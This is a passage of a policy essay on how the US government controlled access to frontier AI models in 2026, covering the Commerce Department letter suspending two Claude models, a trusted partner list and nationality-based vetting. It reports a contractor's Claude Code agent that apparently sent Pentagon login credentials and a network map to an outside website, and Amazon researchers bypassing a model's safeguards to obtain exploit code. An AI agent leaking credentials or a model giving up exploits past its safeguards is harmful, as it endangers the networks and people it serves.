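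Governments can also lose control of how their contractors use AI. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relayed a WIRED investigation into an Accenture contractor who had allegedly connected a personal Claude Code agent to a Pentagon system that intelligence agencies use. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website.

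If the report is right, neither the use limits nor the blacklist helped. A personal account falls outside the department's terms with Anthropic, and banning a supplier doesn't by itself stop anyone from using its product at work. The contractor could probably have passed an identity check, and Accenture is a partner in OpenAI's security scheme. The department was best placed to notice an unapproved agent on its own network. As with AISI's July tests, the missing protection was operational security, which a user's official status doesn't guarantee.

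### June 2026, by date

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on models with advanced hacking ability. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. By its terms, the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or create any right enforceable in court.

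Ten days later the government restricted two models by a different route. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

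On 26 June the administration allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on both Claude models. The table shows who could use each model.

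| Dates in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies | About 20 approved customers |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The US group, with wider access under discussion | Approved customers at first, with wider release planned within weeks |

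The figure for Mythos 5 comes from *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). For four days, companies on the government's list could use the more dangerous Claude model while nobody could use the safer one.

Anthropic made concessions to redeploy Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique that alarmed the government in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models, help from its staff during tests, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

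### The government's reasons

The government acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials passed the findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which relays Politico's reporting.

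RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reported an official's statement that the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take several weeks. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this suspicion in their talks with the company about the controls.

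The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Both accounts may be true if the 90-minute ultimatum came after hours of calls. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Amodei maintained that the bypass was narrow.

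The main factual question is whether the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who once ran security at Facebook, came to a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

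Stamos works for an AI security company, and the NSA may have known things it could not publish. Still, on the public evidence, the bypass was a poor reason to withdraw a model from everybody. The argument about time is better, because differential access is meant to give defenders a few weeks' head start, and government networks are an obvious place to begin. But the order worked against this aim for two weeks, because it also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to repair software. The government corrected that mistake on 26 June, when it let selected defenders and infrastructure providers back in.

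If the suspicion about China was correct, it pointed to a leak in the tightly controlled release of Mythos, and barring foreigners from the public model would not have closed that leak.

### Nationality as a risk signal

Export controls restrict access by place and nationality. They cover goods and technology that leave the country, and also "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the country gets access to controlled technology. The rationale is that the person may take the knowledge home, or that their government may compel them to share it. This makes most sense for an engineer who learns how to build the technology. A chat user gets only the model's answers, though someone who collects millions of answers can train another model on them, as Chinese companies have done with Claude's.

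Commerce may have chosen to send a letter because it was quick. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that letters of this kind don't need one. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, the letter was the first known American use of export controls on a model of this kind.

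Nationality can say something about a user's risk and still be a bad test for access. In an invented example, a model has 10 million users. Of the 6 million foreigners, 600 plan serious harm, and of the 4 million Americans, 100 do. A foreigner is therefore four times as likely as an American to be malicious. Barring all foreigners would remove 600 of the 700 malicious users, but also 5,999,400 honest people, or about 10,000 for each malicious one. If half of the 600 then rented an American's account, 400 malicious users would remain.

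A hostile state could easily get around the rule, since it has more money than most customers of the brokers who resell Claude in China. The rule also does not exclude Americans who mean harm. The fault Amazon reported was in the model's safeguards, so the same prompts would have worked for a user of any nationality.

The June order excluded honest people, including allies. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers were studying the model and British hospitals were piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Within the United States, the order applied to foreign scientists at American companies, some of whom were presumably working on the safeguards. American export rules usually treat permanent residents like citizens, so a developer that checked only passports would have wrongly refused many of them too.

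Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In their open letter, which Bracy describes, they argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models with downloadable weights are only months behind. In their view, the order took good tools from defenders while the country's adversaries were catching up. Stamos called the order "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" for a government that wants to beat China. Their argument is weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

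Nationality is more defensible as one piece of evidence among several than as grounds for a ban. A developer could ask more questions of someone whose government has a record of compelling its citizens to spy. This takes longer and costs more than a ban, so it suits a few hundred applicants for a permissive model better than millions of ordinary users.

### The trusted partner list

The June restrictions ended after 18 days, but the government continued to influence who got new models first. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kessler's testimony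 suggests that the system was not entirely voluntary. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

The White House finished the framework in August. It planned to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). It had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that only the big companies had read the rules, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

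Companies competed to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called a place on the list perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but found nobody outside the administration who could explain how the list worked. A hospital group that wanted to join could not tell whether it needed a better security record, an American owner or political connections in Washington.

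The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, reports in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that there were still no public criteria in October. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the assessments. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

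Such criteria would let an applicant see whether it qualifies and why. They mainly establish whether an applicant needs access, so they would also have to cover how well it can protect its account.

By December the government also had a formal role in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, where it helps review applications for Specialized Access.

### A developer and a state as judges

Developers and states know different things about an applicant. A developer can see how an account behaves and, if it retains data, what the user asks for. A state can draw on criminal records, intelligence about front companies and warnings from allies. Anthropic would struggle to discover that a seemingly legitimate security firm works for a foreign spy agency, and the NSA would not ordinarily know that the firm had spent a week asking Claude about a hospital's network. A sensible arrangement would let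 each contribute what it knows. In June the decisive technical evidence came from a company, and the government's letter lacked the detail Anthropic needed to answer it.

In this case the government published much less than Anthropic about how it decides who gets access, though it ought to be the more accountable of the two because its officials answer to courts and a legislature. Anthropic lists the certificates, contracts and reports that applicants for its security tiers must provide, whereas the administration chose about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol without a published rule. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

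Developers and governments have incentives that distort their judgement in different ways. A developer earns money from the users it approves, so it may be too generous to large customers, and it can use vetting to keep out critics. A state loses no revenue when it refuses somebody, and its officials take the blame for an attack, so they have reason to be too strict. Officials can also use access to reward friends and punish opponents. Nobody has shown that politics shaped the trusted partner list. But the California court found that the same administration had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, so companies have reason to worry about a list without criteria.

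Someone refused by a developer can try another, but a refusal by the state may cut off access to every American model at once. The state's mistakes therefore matter more, and it should offer a better appeals process than developers do. Anthropic got a hearing on the Pentagon's label, but it waited nearly six months for the first final judgement, and the dispute was still unresolved in late November. A small company missing from the trusted partner list is in a worse position, because it may have no written decision to challenge, the June order gives it no enforceable right, and a lawsuit could cost more than the access is worth. Written reasons and a short deadline for review would help such a company far more than the right to sue.
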